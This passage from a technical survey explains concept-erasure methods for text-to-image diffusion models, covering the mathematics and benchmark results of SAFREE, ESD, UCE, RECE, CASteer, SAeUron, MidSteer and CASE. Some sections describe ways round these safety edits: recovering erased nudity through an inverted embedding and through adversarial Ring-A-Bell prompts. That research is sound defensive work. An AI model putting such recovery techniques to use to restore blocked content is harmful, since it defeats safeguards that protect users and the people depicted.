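Yoon and colleagues describe the result as perpendicular to the concept and still inside the prompt's own space. The formula guarantees only that the result stays in the prompt's space, because $P_I$ is applied last and can bring part of the target back. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the prompt's space is just the line through $n$. Projecting $(0,0.8)$ back onto this line gives $(0.384,0.512)$, which has a target component of 0.384, compared with 0.6 before the edit. A real prompt has many tokens and so a larger space, which should make the effect smaller, but it disappears only in special cases, for instance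 when the two projections give the same result in either order.

SAFREE also limits how long the edit lasts. It uses the filtered embeddings only at denoising steps up to

$$t'=\gamma\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

and the original ones at the others. The more the projection changed the prompt, the longer the filter stays on. With the paper's setting of $\gamma=10$ the range is narrow, since the cosine lies between −1 and 1 and $t'$ can therefore only lie between 5 and 8.8. A last component weakens some low-frequency features inside the denoiser, so the complete method is partly an internal edit.

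Yoon and colleagues tested the projection on its own by comparing it with a cruder edit that swaps the marked tokens for empty ones. The projection was slightly better against one set of adversarial prompts for nudity, with an attack success rate of 42% instead of 43%, but worse against another, at 60% instead of 51%. It was also slightly better on ordinary pictures (an FID of 36.5 against 37.6). Most of the suppression seems to come from finding the right tokens, while the projection mainly makes the replacement less disruptive. But it still affects other styles. With Van Gogh as the target, GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the other artists' styles fell from 95% to 85%.

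The loss to neighbouring concepts is easiest to see when a user wants the neighbour but not the target. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh et al., 2026) uses the prompt "a bakery without bread". Models easily leave bread out of a room, but it tends to appear in a bakery because the two concepts overlap strongly in the embeddings. Projecting bread out of the prompt also removes some of the bakery and some of the picture's style.

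Their method, DeRO, has a language model write descriptions both of the unwanted thing and of the scene without it, such as an empty bakery interior. The main direction of each set defines a projection, $P_B$ for the unwanted content and $P_S$ for the content to keep. DeRO then applies the two in both orders and adds the results:

$$\hat{x}=(I-P_B)\,P_S\,x+P_S\,(I-P_B)\,x.$$

The first term in DeRO's sum has no component along the unwanted direction. The second restores some of what was lost in order to keep the scene, but it also brings back a little of the target, as in the SAFREE example, so the removal is incomplete. If the direction to keep is $n$ itself, the sum is $(0,0.8)+(0.384,0.512)=(0.384,1.312)$. Its cosine similarity to the target is 0.28, down from 0.6, and it is longer than the original vector.

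On prompts that exclude an object, DeRO raised an automatic score for following the prompt from 0.46 to 0.60 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.66 to 0.84 on FLUX.1. *Normalized Attention Guidance*, which works inside the attention layers, reached 0.83 on FLUX.1, so on that model editing the text embeddings did about as well as editing the activations. Results for artists' styles were less consistent. With Van Gogh excluded, the images' similarity to a description that included the style fell from 0.75 to 0.34 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but rose from 0.61 to 0.72 on SDXL, a larger model of the same family. In these tests by Park and colleagues, the prompt itself states what to leave out, whereas a safety filter has to work on prompts that ask for the concept or lead to it without naming it.

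## Editing weights and activations: how the methods work

The main argument for editing the denoiser is that every picture passes through it, however the user words the request. An editor can change the denoiser's activations, or change its weights by fine-tuning or with a closed-form edit. These categories overlap because some activation edits can be built into the weights with the same effect.

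### Fine-tuning with a negative prompt as the teacher

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept and no images. It is still a standard baseline, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). The aim is a model that makes an image less probable the more strongly the original model connects it with the concept $c$:

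$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the original weights, $\theta$ the edited ones and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\mid x)$ with the ratio $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$, up to a constant. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then turns each probability into a score, which a diffusion model expresses as a noise prediction. The result is a target for the edited model's prediction:

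$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

At each training step, the edited model partly denoises an image for the prompt "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the original model then makes two predictions for this image, one with the same prompt and one with an empty prompt. The formula combines them, and the optimiser adjusts $\theta$ so that the edited model's prediction for "Van Gogh" moves towards the combination. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps with one image each.

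The target is what a negative prompt would produce. Negative prompting computes $\epsilon^{+}+w(\epsilon^{+}-\epsilon^{-})$, which equals the right-hand side above when the user's prompt is empty, the negative prompt is "Van Gogh" and $w=\eta$. ESD therefore trains the effect of a negative prompt into the weights, so a user can't turn it off by leaving the negative prompt blank.

Ordinary guidance then strengthens the effect at generation time. Write $\Delta$ for the difference $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)$. If training succeeds and leaves the prediction for the empty prompt alone, the sampler computes

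$$(1+w)\big[\epsilon^{\varnothing}-\eta\Delta\big]-w\,\epsilon^{\varnothing}=\epsilon^{\varnothing}-(1+w)\,\eta\,\Delta.$$

At the typical setting of $w=6.5$, even $\eta=1$ pushes the image away from the concept with 7.5 times the original difference.

ESD removed artists' styles better than the run-time negative prompt it imitates. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Images from the unedited model averaged 3.21, images made with the artist's name as a negative prompt 2.22, and ESD's images 1.12. The prompts were phrases like "Art by [artist]", so the positive and negative predictions must have been nearly the same. When they are equal, the negative-prompt rule reduces to the unguided prediction $\epsilon^{+}$, which still produces the artist's style. ESD's target avoids this by starting from the empty prompt,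 which may explain its lower score.

Raising $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to images of other things. For nudity, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. These figures rose to 88% and 14% with $\eta=3$, and to 92% and 34% with $\eta=10$.

#### Which weights to train

The same objective has different effects depending on the weights it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and leaves cross-attention as it was. (The later paper on UCE describes ESD-u the other way round, but *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which replaces ESD's objective with a reward, agrees with the original.)

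ESD-x and ESD-u edit different layers because the layers depend on the prompt to different degrees. When Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, the cross-attention layers helped draw the car only if the prompt included the word "car", while the self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information, helped either way. ESD-x therefore ties the edit to the concept's name. ESD-u changes how the denoiser draws the concept under any prompt, but when Van Gogh was the target, it also removed parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity.

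Later results support this advice. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of NudeNet detections in images generated from the I2P prompts, many of which never mention nudity. There were 646 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 312 for ESD-x and 121 for ESD-u.

Other fine-tuning methods give the model something to draw instead. In the general form that Kim and Qi present, the edited model's prediction for "Van Gogh" should match the original model's prediction for a harmless anchor such as "artist":

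$$\min_\theta\;\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{erase}})-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\rVert^2$$

This is less disruptive than pushing away from the concept, because the target is a prediction the original model would make anyway. Closed-form methods also use a replacement, but apply it to individual matrices.

### Closed-form edits

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrites the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in less than a minute and without training. The editor supplies a list $E$ of embeddings to erase and a list $P$ of embeddings to preserve. Each $c_i$ in $E$ gets a target output $v_i^*$, and the new matrix $W$ minimises

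$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2.$$

The first sum redirects the erased concepts and the second holds the others in place. This is a least-squares problem, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

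The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists span the whole embedding space. To guarantee an inverse, Gandikota and colleagues also preserve every coordinate direction, which adds $\lambda I$, a multiple of the identity matrix, to the sums.

#### An input-side edit in the weights

For erasure, UCE does not choose $v_i^*$ freely. It uses the output that the old matrix gives for a replacement embedding, $v_i^*=W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*$. For an artist the replacement might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. Now every term in the first bracket begins with $W_{\text{old}}$, which one can take outside:

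$$W=W_{\text{old}}\,M,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_{E}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) write the solution in this form, with an extra weight on the preserved concepts.

$M$ is built only from text embeddings, so it is the same for every layer and for both keys and values. For any token embedding $c$, the edited layer computes $Wc=W_{\text{old}}(Mc)$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt reaches the denoiser only through keys and values, so UCE's weight edit is equivalent to an input-side edit that multiplies every prompt embedding by $M$ before passing it to the original model. This includes the embeddings of the empty prompt used for guidance.

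With one concept to erase and no list of concepts to preserve, the formula simplifies to

$$Mx=x+\frac{c\cdot x}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\,(c^*-c).$$

Each embedding $x$ moves in the direction from the concept $c$ to its replacement $c^*$, by an amount that depends on its similarity to $c$. With $c=(1,0)$, $c^*=(0,1)$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the concept moves to about $(0.09,0.91)$, close to the replacement. A neighbouring concept at $(0.6,0.8)$ moves 60% as far, to about $(0.05,1.35)$, so neighbours need to be on the preserve list.

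CLIP's token embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 coordinates, so a single matrix $M$ can map at most 768 linearly independent embeddings to exactly specified outputs. Gandikota and colleagues took a set of 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions only from 31.3 to 30.1, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1.

#### What an invertible M leaves behind

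If $M$ has an inverse, the edit discards no information. Feeding the edited model $M^{-1}c$ gives the keys and values $W_{\text{old}}MM^{-1}c=W_{\text{old}}c$, which are exactly those that the original model computes for the concept. In the case with a single concept,

$$\det M=\frac{\lambda+c\cdot c^*}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2},$$

so $M$ fails to be invertible only if $c\cdot c^*$ happens to equal $-\lambda$.

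The concept may have moved far from its original embedding, though. In the example above, $M^{-1}c=(11,-10)$, which is about fifteen times as long as the original. A text encoder might never produce such a vector from a typed prompt, although someone running the model on their own computer can enter it directly. If the replacement has a similarity of 0.6 to the target, as $(0.6,0.8)$ does, the vector that restores the concept is about $(1.57,-1.14)$, only twice the normal length. A replacement more similar to the target disturbs the model less, but it leaves the concept closer to embeddings that ordinary prompts can produce.

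Gong and colleagues built their method, RECE, around this weakness. After a UCE edit, RECE looks for an embedding $c'$ that makes the edited matrices respond as the old ones did to the concept:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2$$

Since $W_i^{\text{new}}=W_i^{\text{old}}M$, the minimum is zero and is reached at $c'=M^{-1}c$. When Gong and colleagues gave this embedding to a model from which UCE had erased nudity, the model produced nude images again.

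RECE then erases $c'$ with the same formula, as if it were another concept. Doing this directly ruined unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues proved that erasing an embedding of length zero would change nothing, so they added a penalty $\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$ that keeps the derived embedding short. For nudity, they repeat the search and erasure three times, which takes about three seconds in total. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's detections fell from 186 with UCE to 66 with RECE. The distance from the original model's pictures of everyday scenes, measured by FID, rose slightly from 1.8 to 2.8.

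RECE is still an input-side edit. Each round multiplies the weights by another matrix, so after three rounds they are $W_{\text{old}}M_1M_2M_3$, and the product of these matrices is the same for all layers. If each matrix is invertible, so is the product, and some embedding still restores the concept after the last round. The rounds make that embedding harder to find, but measuring how much harder requires recovery tests.

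#### Where the equivalence stops

The argument assumes that the prompt enters the denoiser only through the key and value matrices of cross-attention ($W_K$ and $W_V$). *FADE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts from video models, reports that this is true of Wan2.1. In FLUX.1, the prompt also enters through the text tokens' queries and the pooled vector, which editing $W_K$ and $W_V$ would not change.

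The equivalence also holds only if the same matrix $M$ applies to all layers and all tokens. LocoEdit, a closed-form method that *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, edits only the layers most responsible for a concept, so the other layers still process the original prompt. *ACE* (2025) multiplies the keys and values of the concept's tokens by a gate, so it treats the same embedding differently depending on whether it belongs to a marked word. *Empty SPACE* (2026) requires the edited matrices to be mostly zeros, and in general no single $M$ can produce that pattern in every layer.

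Another difficulty is that the text encoder mixes information between words. In a prompt about an airplane over a harbour, the vector for "harbour" also contains some information about the airplane. *MACE* (2024) deals with this by mapping the keys of the surrounding words to the keys they would have if the prompt mentioned "sky" instead of the airplane. The targets are again old outputs for replacement embeddings, so this step also has the form $W_{\text{old}}M$, but MACE's next step, which trains a small adapter for each concept, does not. The mixing also weakens the protection of other concepts, because their embeddings vary with the prompt. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives this as one reason for its small but consistent errors on concepts it was supposed to preserve exactly.

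#### Multiplying on the other side

One can also multiply the old matrix from the left, $W=E\,W_{\text{old}}$. The matrix $E$ then changes the layer's output, after $W_{\text{old}}$ has been applied to the prompt embeddings. For a single layer, a change to the embeddings can often have the same effect. But that change would differ from layer to layer, so no single change to the prompt reproduces the whole edit. The edit is therefore internal in effect as well as in location.

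Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, use a left multiplication and require it to be orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. With the erased, replacement and preserved embeddings as the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$, they solve

$$\min_{P^{\top}P=I}\lVert PWC_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert PWC_0-WC_0\rVert^2,$$

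which also has a closed-form solution. Their argument for rotation comes from an experiment with pictures of cats. Halving the key and value matrices made hardly any difference, while a small rotation of the whole layer changed what the cats looked like. Rotating each column separately, which breaks the angles between them, badly damaged the images. This was one concept in one small experiment, so it motivates the method more than it proves the principle.

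Like an invertible $M$, an orthogonal $P$ loses no information, because $P^{\top}$ undoes it. Activation edits often use projections such as $I-ss^{\top}$, where $s$ is a vector of length 1. This projection discards the component along $s$, so it can't be undone.

### Activation edits

#### Steering vectors inside the denoiser

CASteer, Gaintseva and colleagues' method, applies the difference-of-means recipe to the outputs of cross-attention. The model generates an image from each prompt in a pair, such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man", and CASteer records the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. For each side of the pairs, it averages these outputs over image positions and over all pairs. It then subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1, which gives a separate steering vector $s$ for each layer and step.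 The experiments used 50 pairs for a character like Snoopy and 210 for nudity.

CASteer does not subtract the same amount of $s$ everywhere. It uses the dot product of $s$ with each position's output $h$ as a measure of how much of the concept is there:

$$h'=h-\beta\,\langle s,h\rangle\,s=(I-\beta\,ss^{\top})\,h$$

The dot products were high where Snoopy appeared in a picture and low throughout pictures of Pikachu or a dog. The edit therefore acts selectively within a single image, which a change to the prompt embeddings can't do as directly.

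With $\beta=1$ this is the projection that deletes the component along $s$. The erasure experiments used $\beta=2$, which reverses the component, so 0.8 becomes −0.8. Gaintseva and colleagues chose this value because a reflection keeps the length of $h$ the same. However, it also turns a component of −0.3 into +0.3, which could add a little of the concept where there was none. A second version of CASteer prevents this by editing only positions with a positive dot product.

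Without this condition, the edit is multiplication by a fixed matrix, so it can be built into the weights. The last step of cross-attention in SDXL is also a matrix multiplication, so one can replace $W_{\text{out}}$ with $(I-ss^{\top})W_{\text{out}}$ and run the model with no extra computation. Each layer then needs a single vector instead of one for each step. Gaintseva and colleagues took these vectors from a distilled version of SDXL that needs only one step. The selective version has to be applied at run time, because no fixed matrix can change positive components while leaving negative ones unchanged.

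On the I2P prompts, CASteer reduced NudeNet's detections from 646 to 12, and to 7 with the condition. It was less effective on broad categories. When it targeted all inappropriate content at once, from hate to illegal activity, the share of images that a detector flagged fell only from 49% to 26%. When it targeted Van Gogh's style, the share of images in which GPT-4o recognised the style fell from 95% to 25%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on other artists also fell, from 95% to 86%.

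Gaintseva and colleagues also tried the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland" after erasing Mickey Mouse, and CASteer removed the character where two fine-tuning methods did not. The paper gives only example pictures for this comparison, but we would expect this result from an edit that responds to the information entering the image, whatever words it came from.

#### Projecting the values

AdaVD, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, intervenes slightly earlier, in the value vectors. Keys mostly determine where something appears in the picture and values what it looks like, so AdaVD leaves the keys alone. It takes the embedding of the concept's last word ("gogh"), computes the value vector $v_t$ that each layer gives it, and removes that direction from the value $v$ of each token in the prompt:

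$$v'=v-\frac{v_t\cdot v}{\lVert v_t\rVert^2}\,v_t$$

The same matrix produces both vectors, $v=W_Vc$ and $v_t=W_Vc_t$, so if $a$ is the fraction of $v_t$ subtracted, then $v'=W_V(c-a\,c_t)$. This is equivalent to subtracting some of "gogh" from the prompt embedding, with each layer calculating its own amount. AdaVD is therefore close to SAFREE's projection of the embeddings, except that it measures similarity after each layer's matrix has stretched some directions and shrunk others.

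The plain projection sometimes removed too much from other concepts. Wang and colleagues therefore weaken it for tokens whose values have a low cosine similarity to the target concept's, which makes the edit nonlinear. They report that their method preserved other concepts two to ten times better than the next-best method they tested.

*Uni-AdaVD* (2026) applies the approach to two newer models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, where it edits the values from text tokens but not those from image tokens. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) removes a larger set of directions for each concept.

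#### Sparse autoencoders

A steering vector is an average over many examples and may contain things that merely accompany the concept. SAeUron, from Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, tries to separate them first with a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a longer list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

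TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ represents, and $b$ is a learned offset. Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder for objects and one for styles, each on the output of a single cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training activations came from 81,600 prompts and all 50 denoising steps.

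To find a concept's features, SAeUron compares images with and without the concept. It calculates each feature's share of the total activation in both groups, then subtracts the share without the concept from the share with it. The difference is near zero for most, and SAeUron selects the few features whose difference exceeds a threshold.

While the model generates an image, SAeUron encodes each activation vector and checks whether the selected features are stronger than their overall average. If so, it multiplies them by a negative number, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because of this last step, the reconstruction cancels out of the sum, and the whole procedure reduces to

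$$x'=x+\sum_{i\in F}(\gamma\mu_i-1)\,z_i\,d_i,\qquad\gamma<0,$$

where $F$ is the set of selected features that pass the check and $\mu_i$ is a feature's average strength on images of the concept. This is steering along several directions at once, with a strength that depends on how active each feature is. As in CASteer with $\beta=2$, the edit goes past zero and pushes towards the opposite. Adding back the reconstruction error protects the rest of the picture, but any part of the concept that the autoencoder failed to capture also survives.

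An autoencoder's features depend on its training data. SAeUron's training prompts covered all 20 objects and 50 styles in the benchmark that Cywiński and Deja later used to test it. A concept missing from the training prompts might have no feature of its own. Even a concept that was included can be spread over several features, according to *SAEmnesia* (2025), which adds supervision during training to tie each concept to fewer features. An autoencoder can also work on the text embeddings, as in Concept Steerers, which makes the method an input-side edit.

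### What the steering formula guarantees

Researchers first justified steering vectors by the fact that they worked. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, connected them to LEACE, an earlier method for erasing a concept from a representation. LEACE looks for an affine map, meaning a matrix $A$ plus a fixed shift $b$, that changes the activations $X$ as little as possible while removing their covariance with a label $C$ that marks the concept's presence:

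$$\min_{A,b}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert AX+b-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{Cov}(AX+b,\,C)=0$$

Zero covariance means that no linear predictor can guess the label from the activations with lower squared error than a constant guess.

The MidSteer paper proves that the projection $h-\langle s,h\rangle s$ solves this problem if the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix. One can see why from the covariance itself. If a share $p$ of the examples contains the concept, then

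$$\text{Cov}(X,C)=p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid C=1]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid C=0]\big),$$

which points along the steering vector. Deleting that direction therefore brings the covariance to zero whatever the distribution of the activations. The assumptions matter for the other half of the claim, that no affine edit disturbs the activations less. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and LEACE takes this into account by using their full covariance matrix.

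The guarantee covers only linear predictors at one layer, and the rest of the denoiser is nonlinear and may still detect the concept. It also holds only at $\beta=1$. At CASteer's usual $\beta=2$, the covariance changes sign but keeps its magnitude, so a linear predictor can recover the concept as well as before. Erasing Snoopy then depends on the denoiser not generating him when the sign of his concept component is reversed.

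Reflection causes visible trouble when the aim is to replace one concept with another. It swaps them, so that an edit turning horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer instead requires the edited activations to have the covariance with "horse" that the original ones had with "motorcycle". Writing $a$ and $m$ for the original covariances with "horse" and "motorcycle", and again assuming standardised activations, the solution is

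$$A=I+\frac{(m-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

This is the UCE matrix for a single concept with $\lambda=0$, applied to activations instead of prompt embeddings. If $m$ is zero, the formula becomes the projection and permanently deletes a direction. If $m$ represents a real concept, the matrix is invertible unless $a$ and $m$ are perpendicular. Whether the edit loses information or moves it therefore depends on whether it deletes or replaces the concept, and both kinds of edit can be made on the input side or inside the denoiser.

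The table gives results for SDXL. The scores are CLIP scores for the named word, and FID compares each method's images with the unedited model's.

| Edit: horse to motorcycle | Horse prompt: "horse" score | Horse prompt: "motorcycle" score | Motorcycle prompt: "motorcycle" score | FID, motorcycle | FID, cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.0 | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| CASteer, reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
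| LEACE adapted for swapping | 51.2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles unchanged. The figures for cows suggest that most of the benefit to unrelated concepts comes from using the full covariance matrix, which LEACE also uses. Estimating that matrix takes more data. The MidSteer experiments used 50,000 samples, while CASteer needs a few dozen pairs of prompts.

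The theory also supports selective editing. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that if an edit changes only the activations that contain a concept, adding the difference between their average and another group's average is the least disruptive way to make the two averages match. Adding a plain vector is therefore sound once one knows where to apply it, which CASteer tries to identify with dot products and SAeUron with thresholds.

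### Steering compared with low-rank fine-tuning

Steering need not come from averages. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, trained a small network to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards an artistic style. It compresses the prompt's embedding into a short code $v$, from which it computes scales $\gamma(v)$ and shifts $\delta(v)$ for the normalised activations $\tilde{h}$ in the middle and later blocks of the U-Net. It then adds

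$$\Delta h=s\,f(t)\,\big(\gamma(v)\odot\tilde{h}+\delta(v)\big)$$

to the activations. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, $f(t)$ restricts the edit mostly to late denoising steps, and the user sets the strength $s$. At $s=0$ the model is exactly the original.

Wu and Summa compared this steering method with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it changes. They trained both methods on the same Art Nouveau images for 5,000 steps, with about the same number of trainable parameters (0.88 million for steering and 0.80 million for LoRA). For a fair comparison, they chose settings at which the two methods' images were about equally similar to the unedited model's, then measured how much closer each method brought the images to real Art Nouveau works.

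Steering moved the images 33% further towards the style than LoRA did at the mildest setting, 41% further at the middle one and 80% further at the strongest. The 80% figure somewhat overstates steering's advantage, because its images had also drifted further from the originals at that setting (a similarity of 0.867, against 0.877 for LoRA). LoRA also became erratic at high strengths, where turning it up further weakened the style. Turning up steering steadily strengthened all four styles that Wu and Summa tried, though they report the matched comparison with LoRA only for Art Nouveau.

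This experiment adds a style, and erasing one may work differently. A smooth control is useful to an artist, but a developer removing a concept needs one setting that works for every prompt.

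## Controlled comparisons of where to intervene

Wu and Summa's test was informative because it matched the two methods on data, training time and size. Papers on erasure usually compare complete methods, which differ in their objectives, data and strength as well as in where they edit. Three studies come closer to isolating the effect of where the edit is made. CASE takes a concept's directions from either the text embeddings or the denoiser's activations. AdvUnlearn applies the same training to either the text encoder or the U-Net. SHIFT edits both routes by which a prompt enters FLUX.1, and one of its tests turns off the steering inside the transformer.

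### Directions from the text or from the activations

UCE and similar closed-form edits describe a concept by its text embeddings, which stay the same throughout denoising. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, tested whether the denoiser's activations describe a concept better. Their method, CASE (Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure), starts from six short phrases, such as "painting by Van Gogh" and "style of Van Gogh". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates ten images from each phrase, each from a different starting noise and in ten denoising steps. At every step, CASE records the output of each cross-attention layer, averaged over the image, which gives 600 vectors per layer. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions among these vectors and keeps enough of them to account for 95% of the variation.

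Before editing anything, Moon and colleagues tested how well each kind of direction generalises to new wordings. They trained one linear classifier on text embeddings and another on activations, each projected onto its own set of directions. Both classifiers learned to separate the six anchors from the same phrases about nine other concepts. When test prompts described the concept in more varied, natural language, the text classifier recognised 12% of them and the activation classifier 66%. With only six activation vectors, the same number as in the text set, the activation classifier still recognised 64%, so the larger number of vectors does not explain the gap.

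These figures count only correct detections and omit the false-alarm rate, so part of the fivefold gap could come from a stricter threshold in the text classifier. The activations also come from a partly formed image, so they probably depend less on the prompt's wording.

CASE then removes the concept's directions while protecting those of related concepts, which it finds in the same way from 54 more anchors. Let $P_F$ be the projection onto the directions to forget and $P_R$ the projection onto the directions to retain. Simply deleting the concept would use $E_0=I-P_F$. CASE looks for the matrix closest to $E_0$ that leaves every retained vector unchanged:

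$$\min_E\;\lVert E-E_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad EP_R=P_R$$

Any matrix splits into two parts, $E=EP_R+E(I-P_R)$. The constraint fixes the first part at $P_R$. Nothing constrains the second, so the closest choice copies $E_0$ there:

$$E=P_R+(I-P_F)(I-P_R)=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

The formula first sets aside whatever part of a vector lies along the retained directions. It then subtracts the forget component of the rest.

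In the earlier two-dimensional example, the target was $u=(1,0)$ and the neighbour $n=(0.6,0.8)$, and deleting the target's direction cost the neighbour 36% of its squared length. With $n$ on the retain list, $En=n$, so the neighbour loses nothing. For the target, the part outside the neighbour's direction is

$$(I-nn^{\top})\,u=(1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.64,-0.48).$$

Of this, 0.64 lies along $u$, so $Eu=(0.36,0)$ and 0.36 of the target remains. In general the edit leaves a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the target, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two concepts. Overlap between the concepts now limits the erasure instead of damaging the neighbour. Protecting a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, would leave 81% of the target.

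The matrix in this example is also invertible. $E$ permanently deletes a direction only if some forget direction is perpendicular to all the retained ones, or if the retain list is empty. CASE uses an empty list for nudity, which has no obvious neighbours of the same kind.

Like the orthogonal edit of Sun and colleagues, CASE multiplies the key and value matrices from the left, with a different $E$ for each of the 16 layers. Left multiplication suits the values because the output of cross-attention is an average of them. The keys come from a different matrix, and the derivation gives less reason to expect the same directions to matter for them. An edit that used directions made from text embeddings would have to multiply from the right, as UCE does.

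In the most controlled test, Moon and colleagues kept the anchors and protection scheme the same but replaced the activation directions with text directions. Averaged over styles, characters and celebrities, the concept still appeared in 39% of images with text directions and 14% with activation directions. Detectors found the related concepts in 61% of their images in both cases. But the activation version also has separate directions for each layer, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of using activations from that of fitting each layer individually.

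Recording only one denoising step left the concept in 74% of images, about as often as without an edit. Using one starting noise instead of ten reduced the concept's rate to 9% but also lowered retention to 53%, presumably because the directions then included details of particular pictures.

The retain list affected the two versions differently. With no protected concepts, both almost eliminated Pikachu but badly damaged other characters. As the list grew to 30 concepts, Pikachu returned quickly with text directions and slowly with activation directions. This follows from the formula if concepts overlap more in the text embeddings than in the activations, since the overlap determines how much of the target survives. On SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, without protected concepts, activation directions suppressed characters over much of the range of settings, but text directions hardly did.

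### How complete methods compare

Moon and colleagues compared CASE with other methods on part of a benchmark that two of them had helped to create. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon or film characters, and three kinds of inappropriate content. A language model lists attributes of each concept, combines up to three at a time and writes about 10,000 prompts from them. The benchmark adds 5,000 prompts in other languages and 1,000 adversarial ones from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that tunes a prompt until its CLIP embedding resembles the concept's. The benchmark also scores image quality, how much computation a method needs, and how well a picture matches the rest of the prompt.

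A face detector identifies celebrities. For styles and characters, a vision-language model compares each image with three reference pictures to decide whether the concept is present. This model was right about 83% of the time in tests on labelled images, so small differences between methods mean little. To look for side effects, the benchmark also checks whether the edited model can still draw what the 100 dictionary words closest to the concept in CLIP's embeddings describe. For example, after ESD removed Pikachu, the edited model drew a recognisable banana in only 20% of attempts, against 80% for the unedited model. None of the seven methods in the original study was best on every measure.

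The CASE experiments cover ten of these concepts, and the table gives the results for styles and nudity. "Target" is the share of images from ordinary prompts that contain the erased concept, and "attack" is the same share for Ring-A-Bell prompts. Retention is the detection rate for nine other artists in the case of styles, and the result of the test with nearby words in the case of nudity. FID compares the generated images with real photographs. Receler trains small added modules against adversarial prompts, and CURE is a closed-form edit similar to CASE but uses text directions.

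| | Style: target | Style: retention | Style: attack | Style: FID | Nudity: target | Nudity: retention | Nudity: attack | Nudity: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.555 | 13.20 | 0.377 | 0.609 | 0.731 | 13.20 |
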